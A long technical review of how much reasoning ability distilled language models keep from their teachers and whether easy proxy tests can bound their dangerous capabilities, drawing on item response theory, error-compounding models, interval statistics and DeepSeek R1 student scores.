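# How Much Ability Distilled Models Keep, and Whether Easy Tests Can Bound Their Dangerous Capabilities

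## Distillation, difficulty and how retention is measured

Distillation is a machine learning method in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its standard form in work on image and speech recognition. Language model developers now routinely use it to train small models that keep some of a large model's ability to reason through mathematics or write software. How much of that ability the student keeps is an engineering question and, more recently, a safety question.

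The abilities that cause most concern are in high-risk domains, chiefly cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Testing them directly is expensive because it takes scarce experts and either realistic computer networks or a working laboratory. It is also risky, because a very thorough test of whether a model can help make a pathogen comes close to making one. Small models are numerous and cheap to run, and anyone can download and modify many of them, so nobody will test each one in a laboratory. Testers would like to give a small model an easy, harmless test and conclude from a low score that it cannot do serious harm. Developers already rely on such substitutes, called proxy tasks, in parts of their written safety arguments.

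Distillation makes it more urgent to bound dangerous capabilities with easy tests, but also makes those bounds less reliable. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicit distillation lets a developer copy a leading model's capabilities without building equally strong safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says the student's capabilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power goes into training. A model's size is therefore not enough to determine what it can do.

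### Three ways to distil

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The oldest form of distillation trains the student to match those probabilities. Both models receive the same text c. The teacher assigns each possible next token a the probability q(a | c), the student assigns it π(a | c), and training adjusts the student to lower

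loss(c) = − Σₐ q(a | c) · ln π(a | c)

and then moves on to the next position. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that this sum splits into two parts. One is the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's, which reaches zero only when the two coincide.

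Much of the value of a larger model's outputs for distillation lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image model may give a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but this is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot, and the difference reflects how the model generalises. To give such small probabilities more influence on training, they divide the model's raw scores by a "temperature" above 1 before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution. When they know the correct labels, they add a second, lightly weighted loss for predicting them. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the softened outputs of a larger network, which made 67.

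Most students of reasoning models learn differently, from the teacher's reasoning traces: the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual procedure. The teacher works through a set of problems with known answers, and the developer discards every attempt that ends in a wrong one. The student then trains on what remains, to lower

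loss = − Σ ln P(trace, answer | problem)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's exact text. This is ordinary fine-tuning on somebody else's worked solutions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made the best-known students of this kind from its R1 model. The objective is closer to probability matching than it looks. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from an AI company, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. It is a noisier signal, since the student sees the one token that the teacher happened to pick and none of the alternatives, and the filter for correct answers tilts it towards the teacher's successes.

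Distillation relies mainly on traces when the teacher is closed, meaning that its developer sells access but keeps the model private. Kajitsuka and colleagues give two reasons. Closed models often do not expose their token probabilities, and even when they do, two model families usually cut text into different tokens, so the probabilities do not line up. Training on plain text avoids both problems. Some closed developers, aware of this, withhold the raw trace as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that extracting a model's protected reasoning can help others reproduce its capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target. An outsider who finds a new small model online may be unable to tell whether it learned from full traces or only from final answers.

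Both methods share a weakness. The student trains on text that another model wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Song and Zheng cite an older worst-case result from imitation learning, in which a small error rate ε on the expert's examples can grow into a total error proportional to εT² over T steps. Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens, so T can be large.

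On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher grade the student's own attempts. In the version described in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), the student writes an answer, the teacher assigns its own probabilities at every position of that answer, and the student shifts towards the teacher at those positions. The improved student then writes again. Thinking Machines compares learning from traces to watching a grandmaster, whose moves occur in positions that a novice never reaches. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach mark each of the novice's own moves. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin each line of faulty reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which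 is predictable from the text before it.

How much ability a student retains can depend heavily on how it was trained, so any retention figure is specific to the training procedure as well as to the pair of models. Thinking Machines reports results from the developers of the Qwen3 models, in which a small student scored 55.0% on a set of hard competition problems after training on teacher text and 74.4% after further training with on-policy distillation. Strict on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, but Song and Zheng list partial substitutes for people who can see only the teacher's text. For instance, the teacher can continue a solution that the student began, or its answers can be used to make a rubric for grading the student's attempts.

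### The tests, from easy to hard

Seven benchmarks recur in the evidence, here in rough order of difficulty.

| Test | What it tests |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic |
| MATH-500 | 500 high-school competition problems drawn from the larger MATH set |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level competition problems |
| AIME | The 30 problems set each year in a US invitational exam for strong high-school students |
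| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, collected continuously so that models are less likely to have seen them |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist questions at the edge of expert knowledge across many fields |

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) designed GSM8K so that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in two to eight steps. They estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so the highest achievable score may be slightly below 100%. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) reports test sets of very different sizes, with 1,319 problems in GSM8K, 675 in its version of OlympiadBench and 30 in AIME 2024.

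The order holds only on average, since MATH, the dataset MATH-500 is drawn from, has AIME problems among its hardest items. No common scale compares the difficulty of a chemistry question with that of a programming task, so for the last three rows "harder than AIME" means little more than that a person would need more expertise.

### What "difficult" means

Benchmark designers mostly define difficulty by how hard problems are for people. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) label each problem from 1 to 5, where 1 marks the easiest problems for humans within a subject and 5 the hardest. Because the levels are relative to the subject, a level 5 problem in prealgebra is not equivalent to a level 5 problem in precalculus. They also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had one hour and no calculator. Scores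 ranged from 40%, for a student who disliked mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

*Omni-MATH* (2024), a set of olympiad problems, treats a competition's reputation as too crude a guide to difficulty and uses a finer scale, with ratings from 0 to 10 taken from a competition mathematics site. For contests the site does not cover, GPT-4o, a language model, estimated the ratings from rated examples, so some of the supposedly human ratings are a model's estimates.

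Difficulty can also be defined as the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Unlike grade levels, this measure applies equally to a proof, a software bug and a network break-in. But it doesn't separate insight from tedious work, so a long calculation counts as difficult because it is slow by hand, even though it is trivial for a program.

The remaining approach measures difficulty by how often models fail, without using human data. *TinyGSM* (2023), a project to teach grade-school mathematics to very small models, calls a synthetic problem "easy" if a model with 350 million parameters gives the same answer as the much larger GPT-3.5-turbo. An early version of that small model got about 50% on the GSM8K test but more than 87% on easy synthetic questions. *TinyGSM* concluded that more training on such questions would not close the gap with the larger model.

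These definitions can disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues note that prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, yet the largest GPT-2 model they tested scored 8.3% on prealgebra, 8.8% on precalculus and 4.8% on number theory. Scores that low are partly noise, but they don't follow the order in which people learn these subjects. Defining difficulty by failure rates can also make a result circular. If a researcher labels problems "hard" because small models fail on them, and then reports that small students do badly on hard problems, the finding is true almost by construction. A claim that retention falls with difficulty is therefore most informative when the difficulty labels don't come from the models being tested.

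### Measures of retention

The basic score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on a single try, usually averaged over many tries to reduce the effect of luck. Averaging does not remove the error that comes from testing on few problems. AIME has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, and for a model whose true rate is 70%, the choice of problems alone can produce a standard error of up to about 8 points.

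Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. It can fall while pass@1, the score with a single attempt, rises. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for many rounds, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@100 peaked early and then fell sharply because the model had become overconfident and its attempts too similar. Pass@k is only useful in practice to someone who can recognise a correct attempt. In mathematics that often requires an answer key, while in a cyberattack the attacker can see whether the break-in worked. Majority vote needs no such check because it samples many answers and keeps the most common one. Cons@64 means a majority vote over 64 samples.

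The retention ratio, the student's score divided by the teacher's, is easy to read but can mislead, partly because it includes ability the student would have had without distillation. In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the teacher (ten networks averaged together) classified 61.1% of audio frames correctly and the student 60.8%, a retention ratio of 99.5%. But a network of the same size as the student, trained without any teacher, got 58.9%, which is already 96% of the teacher's score. It is more informative to report how much of the gap between that network and the teacher distillation closed, which was 1.9 points out of 2.2, or 86%. For language models, the student should be compared with its pre-distillation baseline, the score it got before training on the teacher's outputs. Kajitsuka and colleagues show that studies which leave out this baseline can miss cases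 where distillation made the student worse.

Multiple-choice tests inflate the ratio further, because a model that knows nothing still gets some questions right. With four options the chance rate g is 25%, and the standard correction turns a raw score p into (p − g) / (1 − g). Suppose a teacher scores 75% on such a test and its student scores 50%. The raw ratio is 67%, but the corrected scores are 67% and 33%, which gives a ratio of 50%.

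The hardest distortion to see comes from the ends of the scale. Near 100% there is little room for teacher and student to differ, so almost any student appears to retain almost everything. The log-odds gap allows for this. It converts each score p to ln(p / (1 − p)) and subtracts the student's value from the teacher's. Take an invented pair of models on two tests:

| Test | Teacher | Student | Retention ratio | Log-odds gap |
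|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 95% | 97% | 0.95 |
| Hard | 50% | 28% | 56% | 0.94 |

The student kept nearly all of the teacher's score on the easy test but only 56% of it on the hard one. In log-odds, it fell behind by the same amount on both tests, with odds of a correct answer about 2.6 times worse than the teacher's. Both descriptions are correct. The ratio is more useful to someone who wants to use the student for hard problems, while the log-odds gap is better for checking whether distillation does extra damage to hard reasoning, and there is no sign of that here. However, the log-odds gap magnifies noise near the ceiling. If the teacher's score rises from 98% to 99%, the gap grows by 0.7, and on GSM8K faulty problems alone could account for a one-point difference.

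### A score, an ability and a bound

People often confuse three claims about distilled models. A student *keeps a score* when it does about as well as its teacher on a particular test under particular conditions. It *keeps an ability* when it does about as well as its teacher across the whole kind of work the test represents, including problems that are not in the test. It is *limited to a level* when nobody could get it to perform above that level with any prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Trying to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a justified claim that a model is limited to a level is called an upper bound.

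Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, criticizes inferring a model's ability from its score, which the paper calls the retention assumption. Training and testing constrain only the behaviour someone chose to observe, so two models can match on accuracy and still differ in how they handle unusual inputs or recover from their own errors. Wang cites a study of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed.

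That argument concerns students that are less able than their scores suggest. For safety, the error that matters is the opposite one, where a student is more able than its scores suggest, and an example has been on record since 2015. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of the digit 3 from the data on which a student learned from its teacher. Tested on 1,010 threes, the student still got only 133 wrong. When the researchers raised a single number, the student's bias towards answering "3", the errors fell to 14. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information for the student to learn to recognise threes. A tester who judged the student by the lack of threes in its training data would have greatly underestimated its ability, and one who ran the test without adjusting the bias would still have underestimated it.

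Forecasts of what small models cannot do have a poor record as well. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated the trend from one fine-tuning method and estimated, while warning that this was naive, that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to score 80% on GSM8K. Two years later *TinyGSM* used a different method to reach 81.5% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was trained on synthetic problems and paired with a second small model that picked the best of its answers.

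A low score on an easy test therefore puts an upper bound on a student's dangerous ability only if two conditions hold. The test must have drawn out close to the student's best performance, with allowance for what a determined user could add later. The dangerous task must also require the skill the test measures, so that a model that fails the test would also fail the task. A student that passes may be harmless or dangerous, so its score sets no upper bound on its dangerous ability.

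## What simple models predict about retention and bounds

The earlier example of a student that kept 97% of its teacher's score on an easy test but only 56% on a hard one was invented. However, simple mathematical models produce the same pattern whenever distillation weakens a student by one fixed amount. These models are a useful baseline because only results that depart from them need further explanation. They also show what must be true for failure on an easy test to set an upper bound on a student's ability on a hard task.

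### One scale of ability

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, each test-taker has one ability θ and each question one difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability θ equals a question's difficulty b has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b, so ability and difficulty are both measured in log-odds. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) treats language models as the test-takers and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

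Suppose distillation leaves a student's ability 1.5 units below its teacher's. The gap between their log-odds is then 1.5 on every question, because the question's difficulty cancels in the subtraction, but the retention ratio still depends on difficulty.

| Teacher's ability minus difficulty | Teacher | Student | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 (easy) | 98.2% | 92.4% | 94% |
| +2 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 71% |
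| 0 | 50.0% | 18.2% | 36% |
| −2 (hard) | 11.9% | 2.9% | 25% |

One fixed drop in ability accounts for all four ratios. As questions get harder, the ratio falls toward exp(−1.5), or 22%, but never below it. So if a student with a gap of 1.5 on easy questions retains only 5% on hard ones, one fixed drop on one scale cannot explain the result.

Applying this to published scores takes care, because a benchmark mixes questions of different difficulty. If a test had equal numbers of the easiest and hardest questions from the table, the teacher would score 55.1% and the student 47.7%. The log-odds gap between those totals is only 0.30, even though the gap on each question is 1.5. Differences in log-odds gaps between benchmarks therefore depend partly on how much their questions vary in difficulty.

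*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes two common extensions that change the prediction further. The first gives each question a slope a, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and the log-odds become a(θ − b). Doubling the slope doubles the gap in log-odds produced by the same drop in ability. The second adds a guessing rate c, so that the probability of success starts from c instead of zero. With four answer options and c = 25%, the scores in the hardest row rise to 33.9% and 27.2%, and the retention ratio rises from 25% to 80%. Guessing can therefore hide the loss on hard multiple-choice questions, where it is largest.

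The Rasch model takes the size of the drop as given. A distillation scaling law is meant to describe how that size depends on the student, the teacher and the training data.

### Compounding steps

The Rasch model also does not explain why one problem is harder than another. One reason is length. If a problem takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of success is pⁿ. A teacher that gets 99.5% of steps right would therefore succeed with probability 0.995ⁿ, and a student that gets 98% right would succeed with probability 0.98ⁿ.

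| Steps | Teacher | Student | Retention ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 98% | 1.40 |
| 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 93% | 1.43 |
| 50 | 77.8% | 36.4% | 47% | 1.81 |
| 200 | 36.7% | 1.8% | 5% | 3.48 |

Here the retention ratio has no floor, and the log-odds gap widens as problems get longer. A widening gap is weak evidence that the student lacks some insight that hard problems need, because the gap may widen only because longer problems give the student more chances to make a mistake.

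In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the task length at which a model's success rate falls to s, which is about ln(s) / ln(p). For s = 50%, this gives 138 steps for the teacher above and 34 for the student, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points in single-step accuracy becomes a fourfold difference in task length. They use the formula to argue that short tests understate progress in AI. Similarly, a distilled student can score almost as well as its teacher on short problems and still have lost most of the teacher's ability to complete long ones.

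They also tested language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model is given a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers, and in each turn it looks up one word and adds its value to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model (Qwen3-32B) had fewer than half its runs still free of errors by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have been error-free.

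This happened because accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with wrong ones and found that the more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The formula pⁿ therefore overestimates the success of models that answer directly, and their errors are not independent.

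This model may also be too pessimistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses a well-known version by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which every token has the same chance e of being wrong, so a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The paper argues that errors are not spread evenly, and cites a measure by which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If most of the risk is in those tokens, n should count only them, and a trace of several thousand tokens may contain only a few hundred where the student runs a serious risk of error.

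The more important objection is that models can notice and repair their mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call pⁿ "only a baseline" for this reason and offer a model in which a run is clean, contains an error, or has permanently failed. A run starts clean and has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error. While it contains an error, it has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently and a chance r of returning to the clean state. About 11% of runs survive 100 steps when r = 0, compared with about 64% when r = 25%.

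Suppose a teacher has r = 25% and its student makes errors equally often but never repairs them. After five steps, 98.9% of the teacher's runs survive and 98.6% of the student's, a difference too small for any ordinary benchmark to detect. After 100 steps, the student's runs survive about a sixth as often as the teacher's. Distillation could plausibly fail this way, because a student trained on a teacher's correct solutions sees few examples of the kinds of mistakes it will make itself.

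It is unclear how well real models correct their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on AI agents, cites a finding that models do not reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7%. That could be because a strong model's few remaining errors are the hard ones, but even so, accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model corrects its errors.

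Wang and colleagues used Claude, a language model, to annotate 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the sample includes only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent recovered.

A user can also add error correction from outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. If the student with 98% step accuracy answers each step three times and takes the majority answer, and its mistakes are independent, its step accuracy rises to 99.88%. Its success rate over 200 steps rises from 1.8% to 79%, more than twice the teacher's rate in single attempts.

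Voting corrects only mistakes that vary from try to try. If a student lacks a fact, it will probably be wrong all three times. Still, 1.8% should not be treated as a limit on what a patient user can get the student to do.

### Distillation as a lossy projection

Both models assume that whatever produces a test score also governs performance elsewhere. Wenshuo Wang's paper on what distillation loses, introduced above for its criticism of the retention assumption, attacks this step directly. Write T for the teacher, S for the student, m for the main test score and c₁ to cₖ for other abilities that matter in use. The retention assumption is then

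m(S) ≈ m(T) ⇒ cᵢ(S) ≈ cᵢ(T) for every relevant cᵢ

To show why this does not follow, Wang collects everything one might observe about a model M on an input x into a list Φ(M, x), with one entry for the main score and one for each other ability. Training and testing look at only some of the entries. If P is the operation that keeps those entries and drops the rest, then a successful distillation achieves

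P Φ(S, x) ≈ P Φ(T, x)

and this does not imply Φ(S, x) ≈ Φ(T, x). A floor plan is a projection in the same sense, since two buildings can share one and differ in height. The match also holds only for the kind of input used in distillation, so even an ability that someone measured may differ on unusual inputs.

One example is the student that never repairs its errors, which matches the teacher's short-test score but has an entirely different entry for repair. Wang lists recovery from self-generated errors among the abilities a student may lose while its final answers stay correct. The study of distilled code models mentioned earlier gives another example, since it also found that the students' performance dropped up to 285% more than their teachers' under adversarial attack.

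The argument is correct as a matter of logic, but it predicts very little. It shows that the unmeasured abilities could differ, but not whether they usually do, by how much, or in which direction. Wang mostly discusses losses but accepts that a student may outperform its teacher. The paper also cites evidence that students can inherit what their teachers memorised, which a task score would not reveal. A test that omits a dangerous ability can therefore fail to show whether the student kept or lost it.

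The Rasch model is the extreme case in which projection loses nothing, because one number determines every entry on the list. If abilities were completely unrelated, a test could bound only the ability it measures. A useful bound requires some link between the easy test and the hard task, but that link can be weaker than the one the Rasch model assumes.

### When an easy test bounds a hard one

Let the hard task lie d log-odds above the easy test on one scale. For any model, the log-odds of success on the hard task are then the log-odds on the easy test minus d. So if a tester can show that the student's true success rate on the easy test is at most u, its success rate on the hard task is at most

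1 / (1 + exp(d) · (1 − u) / u)

A weaker bound does not depend on the exact curve. If every model does at least as well on the easy test as on the hard task, then u is an upper bound on performance on the hard task, whatever the value of d.

Both versions require that the test and the task draw on the same skill. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns how much AI helps people do harm, notes that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict real outcomes. It proposes that researchers first show that a proxy predicts similar tasks, for instance with an R² above 0.25 on new data. That would be a low standard for an upper bound, because an R² of 0.25 makes the typical forecast error only about 13% smaller than it would be with no proxy.

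The tasks must also have the same order of difficulty for every model, including the student. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model because models can differ systematically in which questions they do well on. It places models and questions in a shared space, where the distance between them affects the chance of success. Distilled students are likely to be among the exceptions to this shared order because their training can be so narrow. A student that learned mainly from chemistry traces might do better on a chemistry task than on an arithmetic test that other models pass easily.

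This also matters for d, which has to be estimated from other models that attempted both the test and the task. If none of them succeeded at the task, the data show only that d is large. If they are a different kind of model from the student, their d may not apply to it.

The bound also depends on elicitation. If better elicitation could later add e log-odds, the bound must use d − e in place of d. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't explain how testers elicited them is a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which elicitation made a much larger difference than model version. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used larger token budgets and repeated submissions and still describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

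Finally, the test needs enough items, which compete with elicitation for time and money. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends small samples for finding the most an agent can do, because people can then step in when a refusal or a broken tool stops it for reasons unrelated to ability. This works when the agent succeeds, since one success proves that it can do the task. But a student that fails all of five well-supported attempts could still have a true success rate of 45%.

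#### Case A: the student fails the easy test

Suppose a student solves none of 60 easy items. If its true success rate is u, it fails all 60 with probability (1 − u)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% when u is 4.9%, so the 95% upper limit on u is about 5%. If the hard task is 3 log-odds harder, the log-odds at that limit fall from −2.9 to −5.9, and the upper limit on the hard task is about 0.3%. With ten items, the limits would be 26% on the easy items and 1.7% on the hard task.

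The usual error bar doesn't work here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that its formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when a model gets everything wrong or everything right, so 60 failures in 60 attempts would look like proof of total inability. The paper recommends either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which still gives sensible results at those extremes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also prefers Wilson for pass/fail tests. Wilson's 95% interval for 0 out of 60 reaches 6.0%, and the limit on the hard task stays at about 0.3%.

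Further training or better tools could still easily undo the 0.3% limit. If they later added 3 log-odds, the limit would return to 5%, erasing the easier test's advantage. The limit also applies only to a single attempt. At a success rate of 0.26%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 23%. This matters most in cyberattacks, where an attacker may lose little by failing.

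The 60 items also need to be about equally difficult. Otherwise a 5% success rate could come from a student that almost always solves one kind of item, which makes up a twentieth of the test, and never solves the rest. Making every item 3 log-odds harder would only lower its success rate on that kind from 99.8% to about 95%, so its overall rate would stay near 5%. The weaker bound, that the student does no better on the hard task than on the easy test, would still hold.

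#### Case B: the student saturates the easy test

Now take a student that solves 490 of 500 items, and a task that is 4 log-odds harder. This test has eight times as many items, and the Wilson interval for the student's true success rate is narrow, from 96.4% to 98.9%. But the same interval is wide in log-odds, from 3.28 to 4.51. Subtracting 4 and converting back gives a forecast of about 33% to 62% for the harder task.

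The forecast suggests that the student would often succeed, but a tester who wants to rule out danger needs a low upper limit, and 62% is too high. The forecast also leaves out uncertainty about d. If d could be anywhere from 3 to 5, the forecast widens to between 15% and 82%. The ten failures may not reflect the student's ability either. On a benchmark with 2% faulty questions, they could all come from errors in the answer key. The student would then have solved every valid item, and the results would put no upper limit on its ability.

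For the saturated test to support an upper limit of 1%, the hard task would have to be about 9.1 log-odds harder. That gap is too large to measure by giving both to the same models, because a model that succeeds half the time on the hard task would fail only about one in 9,000 items on the saturated test.

A saturated test bounds a long dangerous task slightly better than a short one. If the 500 items were single steps and the dangerous task were 200 such steps in a row with no way to correct mistakes, the top of the interval would limit the success rate to 11%. But if the model took a majority vote of three attempts at each step, and its mistakes were independent, that limit would rise to 93%.

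So a student's failures on easy tasks can be evidence about how dangerous it is. If it passes nearly every task, its ability is above the level of the test, but its score isn't informative about danger because it doesn't measure how far above.

The student's written solutions may contain more information about its ability than its score does. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) selected items that the three strongest earlier models had all solved and collected newer models' correct solutions to them. A language model then compared these solutions in pairs for signs of greater capability. The resulting forecasts of how the newer models would do on harder items had 5.3 times less squared error than a baseline that assumed they were as able as the average earlier model.

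The method was less reliable over a longer history. In mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. The method could also underestimate a distilled student that had learned a style of reasoning no earlier model of its size had used.

### How a second skill breaks the bound

Test questions often need more than one skill. In Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, a language model labelled 9,523 benchmark items and found an average of 2.9 skills in each. Whether a bound survives then depends on how the skills combine. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) contrasts two possibilities: either skill may be enough, or a model may need both. With σ(x) short for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the simplest formulas are

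either skill can make up for the other: p = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

both skills necessary: p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Let θ₁ be general problem-solving and θ₂ specialist knowledge. The easy test needs only problem-solving, at difficulty 0. The student has θ₁ = −3, so it has a 4.7% chance of solving each item and could well score 0 out of 60. All the earlier models had θ₂ = 0, so their results fitted one scale perfectly and put the dangerous task at difficulty 3. The student's forecast success rate on that task is therefore σ(−3 − 3), or 0.25%.

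But this student learned from a specialist teacher and has θ₂ = 4. If knowledge can make up for weak problem-solving, its real success rate is σ(−3 + 4 − 3), or 12%, nearly fifty times the forecast. More test items would not have helped, since the test already measured problem-solving correctly. Checking the scale on earlier models would not have helped either, because none of them had the knowledge that made the scale fail.

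If the task needs both skills, the bound holds, because the student's problem-solving limits the product to 0.25% no matter how much the student knows.

However, an easy test that requires both skills can underestimate the student's dangerous capability. Suppose the test also demands a strict answer format, which the student gets right only 4.7% of the time. With θ₁ = 2, the student can solve 88% of the items but scores only about 4%. On a dangerous task of difficulty 3 with no required format, it would succeed 27% of the time. Refusals have the same effect as format errors, because they lower the score without limiting the ability. An easy test gives a safe bound when it measures only a skill that the dangerous task requires.

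Researchers can check which formula fits a given kind of task. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the formulas on 1,040 planning problems, using models from three families. The formula that required both of two skills predicted held-out answers best, with an average log-loss of 0.325 (lower is better), compared with 0.353 for two skills that could replace each other and 0.357 for a single scale. One skill, working out which actions are possible and what they change, improved with model size and with reasoning before answering. The other, working out which states a plan could reach or had to pass through, barely improved with either.

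A tester who wants an upper bound would look for a lasting weakness in a necessary skill. Huang and colleagues found a weakness in planning, but they studied models as released, without training them further on planning. Distillation from a teacher that plans well would be that kind of training, so the weakness they found cannot yet serve as a limit on a distilled student.

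## Scores of released distilled models

The best-documented distilled models are six that DeepSeek made from its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek released them in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and later described them more fully in the supplement to a Nature article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Newer small models perform better, but few later releases document the teacher and the training recipe as clearly.

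R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The students were built from open models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on them, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers, although it expected this to raise the scores substantially. The figures below are percentages of problems solved on a single try. They are results from a simple training method, not the highest scores that models of these sizes can reach.

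| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B student | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 7B student | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

### How much one drop in ability explains

The 1.5B student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 (83.9 / 97.3), a test of ordinary competition mathematics, but only 36% on the harder AIME (28.9 / 79.8).

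The gaps between teacher and student on the two tests are much closer in log-odds than in raw scores. On MATH-500, the teacher's log-odds are ln(0.973 / 0.027) = 3.58 and the student's are ln(0.839 / 0.161) = 1.65, a gap of 1.93. On AIME, they are 1.37 and −0.90, a gap of 2.27. DeepSeek published only the scores; the log-odds and gaps are calculated here.

The student's log-odds on MATH-500 are 1.93 lower than R1's. If distillation caused the same drop on AIME, where R1's log-odds are 1.37, the forecast for the student would be 1.37 − 1.93 = −0.56, which is a score of 36%. The student scored 29%. One fixed drop in ability, as in the Rasch model, therefore accounts for about 43 of the 51 points between teacher and student on AIME.

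The same calculation for all three students gives the following ratios and gaps. The GPQA column corrects for guessing, since each question has four options.

| Student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 97%, gap 0.78 | 91%, gap 0.40 | 80%, gap 0.51 | 87%, gap 0.37 |
| 7B | 95%, gap 1.03 | 70%, gap 1.15 | 52%, gap 1.24 | 57%, gap 1.17 |
| 1.5B | 86%, gap 1.93 | 36%, gap 2.27 | 19%, gap 2.51 | 26%, gap 2.25 |

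For the 7B student, the ratio ranges from 52% to 95% while the gap barely changes. The 32B student has its largest gap on MATH-500, the easiest test, but this is weak evidence because its three-point deficit there is only 15 problems and the gap has a standard error of roughly 0.3.

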